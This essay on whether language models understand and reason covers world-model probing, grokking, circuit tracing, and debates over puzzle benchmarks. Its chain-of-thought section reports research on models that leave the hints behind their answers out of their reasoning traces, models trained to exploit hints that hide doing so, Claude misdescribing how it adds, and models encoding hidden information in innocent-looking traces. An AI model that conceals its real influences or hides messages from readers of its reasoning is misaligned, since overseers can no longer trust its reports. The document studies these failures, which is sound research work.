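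Because the simple probes failed, it was unclear whether the network stored a board or only the information needed to work one out. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier team had trained its probes to detect the wrong labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player who moves next. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so a simple probe trained to detect black works poorly. Simple probes trained to detect "mine" and "yours" could read the board almost perfectly.

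In 2024 researchers studied how Othello-GPT works out the state of the board and found a messier process than earlier work had suggested. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the network seems to rely on many local rules, such as one that updates particular squares only when a player has just moved to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network track how far the game has gone and favour squares that players tend to fill late. Near the end of a game, the network seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board.

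Othello-GPT represents the board internally and uses that representation, but it doesn't seem to have the short rule about trapped discs that a person learns in a minute. It is a good counterexample to the claim that predicting text can only produce surface statistics, but weaker evidence about language models in general. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, and the moves determine the state of every square. A conversation about an unemployed man's prospects doesn't describe such a small set of possibilities, and its words don't fully determine his situation.

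### Street maps of Manhattan

A network can also pass the test of legal moves while knowing nothing about the game. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

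A harder test used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each taxi trip became a line of text giving the start, the destination and the compass direction of each move. Some networks trained on the shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after small random changes to the map's distances, and some on random wandering. Nearly all of the networks' next moves were legal. The network trained on the shortest routes also found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new trips.

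Vafa and colleagues' main test checks whether a network treats two taxis alike when they reach the same corner by different routes and are heading for the same place. The same onward routes are open to both taxis, so a network with a proper map should score 1. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50. When they tried to draw the map implied by the second network's routes, it included streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

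Vafa and colleagues tested the practical consequences by forcing the networks to take detours. They replaced some of each network's chosen moves with the legal moves it ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The network trained on shortest routes went from 99 per cent valid trips to 66 per cent when 1 per cent of its moves were replaced, and to 6 per cent when 10 per cent were replaced. The network trained on random routes coped much better, and still completed half its trips with three-quarters of its moves replaced.

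These tests all measure behaviour, so a failure could mean either that the network has a bad map or that it uses a good map badly. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activity inside the network trained on random wandering and found an excellent map. They could reliably read the taxi's position at 99.6 per cent of intersections. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they also edited the network's activity to change the taxi's encoded position to a different corner one move from the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network chose the move that would have been right from the new corner. With an edit towards a random corner, the figure was 8 per cent.

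Most of the network's mistakes came from losing track of its location. It represents thousands of intersections in a space too small to keep them fully separate, so activity representing one intersection also slightly activates others. On long trips that are still far from their destination, which the training data almost never contained, the signal for the correct intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct signal, the share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

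This result corrects Vafa and colleagues about one network but not the others. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position at only 13 per cent of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes, and at 17 per cent in the one trained on slightly altered distances. The network that was best at finding the shortest route across Manhattan therefore had a much poorer map than the one trained on random routes.

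Vafa and colleagues gave a similar test to ordinary language models, using puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues could follow. It scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. Nobody has examined GPT-4's internal workings to see whether it was also losing track of which seating plans were still possible.

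### Planets and the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to cannonballs and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the law that explains them.

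They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it a little further to give the force on each planet, and fitted a formula to its answers. The right formula is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Twice the distance means a quarter of the force. Vafa and colleagues repeated the fitting on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and distance did not come into it. The same procedure found Newton's law every time when they applied it to a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

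The researchers also tested three language models whose training text must have included Newton's law many times: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given for ten of them, and had to predict the other forces. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The trial covered only five solar systems and models that are now old, but it distinguishes being able to state a law from recognising a case of it.

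*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the orbit network's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more closely related than distant ones, and the network never fully learned which were close together. This made it hard to work out an inverse-square law, which depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors didn't build up.

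With those changes, what the network learned depended on how much of the past it could see. Given a long stretch of the orbit, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler would have. Given only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force. Newton's law explains why so little history is enough. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt²

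and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. A network that can't see the whole curve has to find some other way to predict, and the force is a good one.

Liu and colleagues knew which law they hoped to find when they chose how far back the network could look, so the network did not discover physics unaided. Their result does show that the failure was not inevitable for this kind of network. It also supports Dr Decode's suspicion of test scores, because a network can predict orbits well with either Kepler's method or Newton's, but only Newton's would help predict the path of a cannonball.

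### From memorising to calculating

The clearest known case of a network finding a general method involves addition on a circle, like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and another group of colleagues trained a tiny network on such sums, using a circle of 113 numbers. On that circle, 55 + 71 makes 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113.

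The network soon got all its training examples right and nearly all other sums wrong, as you would expect if it had memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on the other sums began to rise, eventually reaching nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what had changed. The network had learned to treat each number as an angle, so that 55 is 55/113 of a full turn. To add two numbers, it combines their angles using rules from school trigonometry, such as

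cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

Going past a full turn brings you back round the circle, so the network never has to subtract 113. It then gives every candidate answer *c* a score, which is highest where *c* matches the sum:

score = cos(2π × k × (a + b − c) / 113)

Here *k* is the number of times that the circle wraps round as *c* runs through all 113 numbers. One circle isn't enough, because neighbouring answers score almost the same. The network used five values of *k* and added up the scores. Two values, chosen here for illustration, are enough to see how it works for 55 + 71:

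| Candidate answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.998 | 1.58 |

The slow circle barely separates 13 from 14, and the fast one barely separates 13 from 30, but only 13 scores well on both.

Nanda and colleagues switched off parts of the network at different stages of training and found that the general method had been growing while the network still seemed to be only memorising. The training included a penalty for large weights, which pushed the network to drop the memorised answers once the method worked. Accuracy on new sums rose sharply as those answers faded. Anyone who had tested only the network's answers just before then would have missed the method forming inside it.

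Beckmann and Queloz count this as grasping a principle, and it is much closer to EQUATION than to LOOK-UP. But EQUATION also works for the Moon if you change the value of *g*. This network has 113 built into its weights, so you can't use it to work out what would follow on a circle of 12. By Woodward's standard, it understands its own circle quite well but has no understanding of circles in general.

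### Tracing a fact and a rhyme

These networks are all small, and each does one thing. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model. They built a more readable imitation of the model out of features, which are patterns of activity that tend to correspond to something a person can name. They used the imitation to trace which features influenced which others, then checked the result by intervening on the real model.

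In one test, Lindsey and colleagues prompted a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model took two steps and used the result of the first in the second, rather than relying only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. A direct route between the two cities also worked alongside the longer one.

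They also had the model write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote the first word of the second line, which ended with "rabbit". They had expected it to write most of the line before looking for a rhyme. When they suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they put in features for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though it didn't rhyme.

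A model that produces one token at a time can therefore choose the end of a line of verse first and write towards it. This answers the claim that "it only predicts the next word" more directly than the general argument that a training objective doesn't determine what a system does. Planning one line ahead is still far more limited than thinking about someone's next ten years.

### Three levels of understanding, and a committee

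Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to divide understanding into three levels. They start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how things are connected.

At the level of **conceptual understanding**, a model connects the different ways the same thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input named it, described it in another language or showed a picture of it. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

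**State-of-the-world understanding** means connecting concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and keeping track of facts that change, as Othello-GPT does with the board. **Principled understanding** means finding a rule that ties many facts together, as the network did with addition on a circle.

The division is useful because a model can reach different levels for different subjects, or even for the same question. This also makes models awkward to compare with people. Training puts little limit on how many methods a model can acquire for one task, and the model tends to run them in parallel. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it combines one route that starts from words like "plays" and favours sports of every kind with another that goes from Jordan to basketball. Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a huge committee whose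 members differ wildly in expertise and mostly work alone.

Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that correctly handles the form of a logical argument, but cruder mechanisms that respond to how plausible the statements are can override it. As a result, the models are less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits.

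Like language models, people use rules of thumb and are worse at judging arguments with silly conclusions. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ because they can notice this and overrule their first reaction, and because they try to explain many things by a few principles. That describes careful scientists better than it describes most people most of the time. But it gives us a reason to trust someone who has shown that they grasp a principle, because they will probably apply it next time. With a language model, even finding the right mechanism inside it doesn't guarantee that this mechanism will produce the next answer.

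### How much researchers can see

The index page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic publishes this research, still describes it as surprising that "nobody really knows how [language models] work internally". Researchers have had real but scattered successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers find features by training a second network to break the first one's activity into simpler parts, but Beckmann and Queloz note that some of those parts may be products of the method rather than things the model uses.

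At least one leading team has settled for more practical aims. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explained why his team now starts from specific safety problems in current models and looks for whatever helps solve them.

Researchers can also translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text without working out the mechanism, as Karvonen and colleagues do with activation oracles. A translation might show that a large model represents Texas when someone asks about Dallas. But like a probe's reading, a translation by itself is evidence only that the information is there. To learn whether the model used Texas to reach Austin or took the shortcut, researchers still have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes.

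## When a model writes out its reasons, is it reasoning?

Researchers had to trace and alter a network's activity to find out how it got from Dallas to Austin. Reading a model's reasoning trace is much easier, because its steps are in ordinary language. Whether writing such steps counts as reasoning depends on what reasoning requires, which philosophers dispute even for people. Experiments can test the separate question of whether the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

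A short argument, adapted from Shea's *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2021), is enough to compare the main accounts of reasoning:

1. All meerkats are skittish.
2. Oleg is a meerkat.

*Conclusion:* Oleg is skittish.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *What is inference?*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012) asks how inferring a conclusion differs from merely thinking it next. He argues that it isn't enough for the premises to cause the conclusion. Whenever a depressive thinks "I am having so much fun", this may cause him to think how much suffering there is in the world, but he hasn't inferred the suffering from the fun. Boghossian's taking condition says that you infer a conclusion only if you take your premises to support it and draw it because of that.

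It is hard to say what this "taking" is. It may be a further belief that if the two premises are true, then Oleg is skittish. But Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows that this belief can't work by serving as another premise. The Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles writes down a third, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be. The Tortoise accepts this too, then asks for a fourth, that if the first three are true, the conclusion must be, and so on without end. At some point a reasoner has to move from premises to conclusion without adding another premise.

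Boghossian knows this and looks for other accounts of taking. On one account, the premises are your reasons if you would cite them when asked. He replies that what you would say may be good evidence of your reasons but can't make them your reasons, because a reason must have helped to bring the belief about. He also considers whether a reasoner follows a rule. But to apply a rule, you seem to have to recognise that it covers your case and conclude what it requires, which is already an inference. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Inferential Transitions*, he ends up treating rule-following as impossible to analyse further.

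On this account, a chatbot infers that Oleg is skittish only if it believes the premises and takes them to support the conclusion. If models have no beliefs, they fail the first condition, and Millière and Buckner call the case for model reasoning on such views "somewhat tenuous". But the second condition seems to exclude some human reasoning too. Boghossian describes Luke, a child playing hide-and-seek, who sees his friend's bicycle against a tree, thinks the friend wouldn't have left it where he was hiding, and concludes that the friend must be behind the hedge. Luke is surely reasoning, though he may have no concept of a premise or of one belief supporting another. In later work, Boghossian says that quick, effortless inferences seem to involve no state of taking the premises to support the conclusion. If taking requires so little of Luke, it is less clear what a model would lack, other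 than consciousness or beliefs.

### Rules that work on any subject

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum set a lower standard, which they call a bare inferential transition, a step from one thought to another that happens because of the thoughts' structure and a logical rule built into the system. The thoughts must have parts, as a sentence has words. A rule is built in if the system produces the matching conclusion whenever thoughts of the right form occur, unless something interferes. The system doesn't have to represent the rule, and this avoids Carroll's regress. The step doesn't have to be conscious either.

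For Oleg, the rule would take the system from "All Fs are Gs" and "x is an F" to "x is a G". Someone could also get to "skittish" by association, having often heard the word with "meerkat". Inference and association respond differently to evidence. If you learn that bananas are really red, and that every yellow one you have seen was part of a prank, you will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. An association between "banana" and "yellow" would remain, and would fade only after you had repeatedly met one without the other.

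Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite evidence that people make such inferences unconsciously. In one experiment, people saw a statement of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, then p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice. This made them readier to respond to q, but flashing q instead did not make them readier to respond to p. Association alone should have worked in both directions, since the statement mentioned both p and q, but only the inference from p to q is valid.

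Shea asks whether a system handles every subject by the same procedure. If you know how to handle "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man", you know a lot about how to handle the same argument about Oleg. But a system might go straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks". Shea calls that step content-specific because it depends on a fact about dogs, and knowing it doesn't help you work out what to conclude about a parrot. People use both kinds of step.

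Neural networks can learn general mechanisms. Millière and Buckner describe a network trained on small programs in which one variable takes its value from another, as when *a* is 7, *b* equals *a* and *c* equals *b*. The network first learned shortcuts for particular cases, then a general mechanism for following the chain, whatever the variables and values. In commercial language models, however, cruder mechanisms can override the one that handles logical form.

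Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat interference from another part of the system as an error of performance, and they allow that a mind can have a rule built in even if the rule describes only a small share of its actual steps. By their definition, a model that often rejects valid arguments with silly conclusions could still have the rule. But anyone could excuse a long run of failures in this way, so the claim that a model has the rule needs separate evidence, such as results from interventions on its mechanism. It also remains open whether a model's internal lists of numbers have parts in the way that sentences do.

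### Reasoning without sentences

Animals may reason without anything like sentences. A jackal that has chased meerkats before might see a new one that looks like the others and creep up on it instead of charging. Buckner's standard, which he and Millière describe as a lower bound for inference, would count this as reasoning if the jackal sorts the new case by its similarity to old ones and this method suits the jackal's environment. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) takes a related view, placing mental steps on a continuum from blind causation to conscious inference in words.

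To meet this standard, a model's internal steps must follow procedures that carry over to new cases, instead of replaying memorised pairs. The model that still found the right capital when researchers swapped Texas for California plausibly met it. The standard's weakness is that it seems to allow reasoning that works only on familiar subjects. The jackal, for example, could not follow an argument that all meerkats are bishops. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will cope with unfamiliar arguments therefore learns more from testing whether it follows general rules.

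### What written steps do for a computation

Suppose someone puts a ball under one of five cups and gives a model a list of a hundred swaps, such as "exchange the second cup and the fifth". If the model has to say immediately where the ball ends up, it has only one run through its network. The network has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces the next token. The model might find a shortcut for a short list, but it will fail on a long enough one.

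With a reasoning trace, the model can write down where the ball is after each swap. This text becomes part of its next input, so each swap is an easy problem that requires only the ball's last position and the next swap. Millière and Buckner report that mathematical results confirm that this lets a model solve serial problems that it can't solve in a single run.

This is a good reason to have models write steps, but it doesn't guarantee that the steps show how they got the answer. Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested the link between steps and answers in "Beyond Semantics" (2025) by training networks to find routes through mazes. Networks trained on traces (written steps) that correctly recorded a standard search method sometimes wrote invalid traces and still found a correct route. Others, trained on mazes paired with traces from different mazes, did about as well, and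 better in some tests. So a correct answer is poor evidence that the steps before it were correct, or even relevant.

The maze results leave open the possibility that some traces contribute to the answer. If the list of swaps is too long for the network to handle in one run, the trace has to record the ball's position somehow, though perhaps not legibly. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites work by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt showing that models can encode information in the wording of a trace that looks ordinary to a human reader. It also describes experiments in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' traces short or inserted mistakes, which changed the answers much more on some tasks than on others.

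### Hints that the trace leaves out

Researchers can test whether traces leave out real influences by planting one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its trace mentions the hint. The switch is good evidence that the hint influenced the answer, so a trace that doesn't mention the hint is incomplete.

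In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention the hints that change their answers. They used six kinds of hint, some presented as a person's opinion and others hidden in metadata or in code that appeared to be for marking the answers. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Explanations that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation includes what influenced the answer. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

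Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low rates are not inevitable in reasoning models. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

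Most users read the answer and skip the trace, if they can see it at all. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where one of these models had followed a misleading hint. In 11.8 per cent of them, neither the trace nor the answer mentioned the hint. Someone who read only the answers would have missed it in more than half of all cases. When the hint was a professor's opinion, both the trace and the answer usually mentioned it, but when the hint appealed to consistency, only the trace mentioned it in 72.2 per cent of cases.

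### Is an incomplete reason a false one?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests treat incomplete explanations as unfaithful ones. A network performs a vast number of operations, so any account of its computation in a few sentences has to leave most of them out. They ran hint tests on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that at least 80 per cent of the traces did not mention the hint, then examined those traces in other ways.

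In one test they replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the model then gave a different answer, the trace had affected its original answer. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many of their settings, and in up to 60 per cent in one. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the trace even when the trace doesn't mention it. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write an argument for A, and that argument might then lead it to answer A. The argument would have helped to produce the answer, but the trace wouldn't show why the model argued for A.

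They also let the models try each question many times. With the professor's hint, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that single traces are often merely incomplete. But a small chance on each attempt soon adds up. If a model mentions the hint with probability *q* each time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is

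1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁶

which is already 89 per cent when *q* is 13 per cent. So the result shows that the model can mention the hint, but gives little comfort to someone who reads one trace. For hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra attempts made hardly any difference.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove its written steps were fake. But even in their own test with the three dots, the answer usually stayed the same in most settings. The omitted influence may also be the one thing that someone checking a model for bias needed to know.

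### How Claude adds

An explanation can also be false. Jack Lindsey and his colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found two routes working in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was Claude's answer.

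When researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had apparently learned to add by practicing predicting sums, and to explain addition from people's explanations. Nothing in its training had required its explanation to match the method it used.

Claude gave this explanation after it had answered, so it wasn't a reasoning trace. If Claude had written out the columns of a long sum before answering, the carried digits would have been part of its input, and it might well have used them. But the example illustrates Boghossian's point that citing a reason doesn't make it yours well, because Claude cited a carried 1 that had played no part in its answer.

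Claude may still have been reasoning about the sum. Combining an estimate with an exact last digit is a sensible method that works for many pairs of numbers. Claude was wrong about how it had reached 95, but a system can reason well while knowing very little about how it does so.

### People misreport their reasons too

In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but from left to right, 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the shoppers chose them, so position mattered. None of the shoppers mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their choice, and explain it using common beliefs about why people do such things. Claude's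 explanation that it carried the 1 was rather similar.

People can reason without reporting it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss Marcus, who goes through a brutal initiation to join a student fraternity and afterwards likes it more than someone who joined a similar one without any trouble. Associating the fraternity with the initiation should have made him like it less. Their explanation is that he unconsciously reasons that only a stupid person would suffer so much for a mediocre club, that he isn't stupid, and that the club must therefore be excellent. If asked, Marcus would probably say instead that he likes the people. The effect disappears in people who think they are stupid, as it should if they lack the second premise.

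People also reason better about some subjects than others. In a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Most people choose the A and the 4, but they should choose the A and the 7, because the 4 can't break the rule. They do much better when the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone with a beer must be old enough. They then check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old, who correspond to the A and the 7. Millière and Buckner report that Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in language models, which were more accurate when the logical answer was also plausible. The models were also less confident on the problems that people took longer to solve.

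These comparisons defeat a common argument against machine reasoning. People also give false reasons and stumble over unfamiliar content, so these failures don't show that a system can't reason. The comparisons give weaker support to the claim that models do reason, because models learn from human writing and could pick up the pattern of our mistakes without the process that produces them.

The parallel between people and models is also weaker when people work on paper. The shoppers were explaining a snap judgement, but a person doing long division by hand normally uses each written line to get the next, so changing a digit usually changes the final answer. How much a model's answer depends on its written steps varies from task to task, and the networks trained on other mazes' traces did well without any relevant written steps.

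For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the written steps were the model's own reasons. If every line of a proof follows from the ones before, the theorem is proved, however the model found the proof. Advice is harder to check in this way. Suppose a man tells a chatbot he would like to become a fitness instructor, and it recommends the job, saying that he is in good shape. His fitness may be a good reason, but he can't tell from the reply whether the chatbot was only agreeing with him. He would learn more by starting a new conversation, leaving out his preference, and seeing whether the chatbot still recommends the job.

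## How can a model prove great theorems and still fail simple questions?

Sceptics about machine understanding often compare a model's best work with its silliest mistakes. Millière and Buckner note that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems can still fail variations of the old trick question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Asked to compare one kilogram of metal with two kilograms of feathers, a model trained on many copies of the original riddle may still answer that they weigh the same.

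The sceptic's argument from such brittleness runs like this:

1. Anyone who understands a problem can also solve a trivial variant of it.
2. Language models solve well-known problems but fail trivial variants.

*Conclusion:* the models didn't understand the well-known problems, and got them right in some other way, such as by having seen them before.

The first premise is not quite true even of people. Most people can work out which drinkers' ages to check, but fail the same puzzle when it is about letters and numbers. Still, failing a variant that requires nothing more than the original is some evidence that the original success did not come from understanding. Two papers from June 2025 supplied the best-known evidence for the second premise.

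### Correct definitions, wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a small number of regular ways. Someone who wrongly thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, for example, will define it wrongly and write haikus that are wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions, which the paper calls a keystone, are therefore enough to catch people's misunderstandings. But if a machine can misunderstand haikus in ways that no person does, it might answer every keystone question correctly and still not have the concept. The paper calls this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages with nothing behind their façades.

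Researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right, but they often misapplied the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed about 40 per cent of the time when they had to produce an example, or edit one so that it did or didn't fit the concept, and about 27 per cent of the time when they only had to say whether something was an example. (The published figure for the second task is 0.55, because the paper doubles the error rate so that random guessing scores 1.) In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

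In another test, a model had to make up an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classify what it had made up. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting notions of the same concept. That fits GPT-4o but not every model they tested. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a reasoning trace, contradicted itself only about 2 per cent of the time but got 52 per cent of the editing tasks wrong, so most of its mistakes must have had some other cause.

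The comparison with people is the weak part, because no group of people did the same tasks. The researchers instead inspected the errors and judged that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make them. That seems right for rhymes but is less clear for the psychological biases, where the examples came from an internet forum on which people ask whether they are overreacting, and sensible readers might disagree about them. A definition is also a poor test of understanding, since plenty of students can recite one that they can't use. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection and tried also requiring a model to classify several examples correctly before they counted it as passing. Performance on further examples improved only modestly.

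### Towers, rivers and long answers

The second paper came from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes

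2ⁿ − 1 moves

so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

On the easiest puzzles, models without reasoning traces did as well as models with them, or better. Traces helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest, every model's accuracy fell to roughly zero. Models began to write shorter traces as the puzzles approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. Telling the models exactly which procedure to follow made no difference, which suggests that finding the procedure wasn't the hard part.

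Alex Lawsen replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), with Claude Opus doing most of the drafting. Lawsen pointed out that one of the puzzles, River Crossing, was sometimes impossible. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, but the models had still scored zero for not finding one.

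Lawsen also objected that the longer answers exceeded the models' output limit. At about ten tokens a move, thirteen disks need about 82,000 tokens, and the models could write only 64,000. But most of the models had collapsed before nine disks, which need only about 5,000. Lawsen concedes this, and suggests that the models were cutting their answers short. In someone else's rerun of the test, one model's output ended with a note that it was stopping there to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, several models nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

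The program is weaker evidence than it looks, because writing one for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for students, and a model could reproduce it from memory. Simple slips seem a better explanation of the collapse. Suppose that a solver knows the procedure perfectly and makes each move correctly 99 per cent of the time. Its chance of a flawless solution is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for every move:

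| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The solver understands the ten-disk puzzle as well as the five-disk one, even though this looks like a sudden collapse on a graph. This would also explain why providing the procedure didn't help.

Slips can't explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure at River Crossing. With three pairs, the puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, but the model typically went wrong after about four, although it could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that its training data included few examples of River Crossing. If so, this failure is the best evidence for brittleness in their paper, and neither of Lawsen's objections applies to it.

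### Which of these failures remain

All these models are now old. If they struggled because the problems were unfamiliar, ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of newer ones. It is a set of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what to do and even what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, according to figures Zvi Mowshowitz collected in two posts that month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent.

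A gap between people and models therefore remains, but it has changed since March. Astra also scored 100 per cent when the testers used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so at least some of its failures on the standard setup must have come from the setup itself rather than from an inability to work out the games.

Long sequences of exact steps are now within reach too. In November a mathematician working with Claude released a computer-checked proof 17 million lines long. Proof-checking software detects mistakes so that someone can fix them, and the models in the Apple experiment didn't have that help. Even so, it seems unlikely that 255 moves of a puzzle mark a natural limit.

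People who use the models for mathematics still find their abilities uneven. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours but makes the work only about 50 per cent faster overall, because it is still bad at other parts of the job. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, reports that a single prompt can now solve some, but by no means all, of the problems she had tried and failed to solve herself. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, writes that models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which tend to be cryptic, badly motivated and full of needless calculation. This is roughly the reverse of the 2025 Potemkin result, in which models could explain a rhyme scheme but not use it.

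### A map that nobody had written down

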